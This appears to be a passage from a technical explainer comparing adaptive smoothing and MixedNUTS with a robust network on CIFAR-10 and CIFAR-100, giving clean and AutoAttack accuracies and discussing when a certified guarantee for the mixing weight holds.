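The table compares the two methods with the robust network that Bai and colleagues used. "Attacked" means accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. None of these robust networks uses a vote over noisy copies.

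| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network alone | 93.3% | 70.7% | about 75% | about 43% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.2% | 68.1% | 85.2% | 38.7% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.2% | 69.7% | 83.1% | 41.8% |

The accurate network in adaptive smoothing had a clean accuracy of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.4% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the robust network's clean accuracy was about 16 points lower. The mixture recovered about 10 of those points but lost about 4 points of accuracy under attack. MixedNUTS had lower clean accuracy than adaptive smoothing but better resistance to attack.

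Adaptive weights depend heavily on the attacks used in training. In a test on CIFAR-100 with a different robust network, a weight-choosing network trained on a simpler attack gave 84.0% clean accuracy but only 23.5% under AutoAttack. Training it on parts of AutoAttack lowered clean accuracy to 80.9% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 32.9%. The robust network alone had 69.2% clean accuracy and 37.0% under AutoAttack.

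The guarantee for a fixed mixture doesn't automatically apply here, because an attacker may be able to push α below one half. Bai and colleagues point out that setting a minimum value for α restores the guarantee. With a minimum of 0.6, for example, the robust model again needs a certified lead of 0.67. The table reports accuracy against particular attacks, and adversarial training alone doesn't prove that the robust model keeps such a lead.
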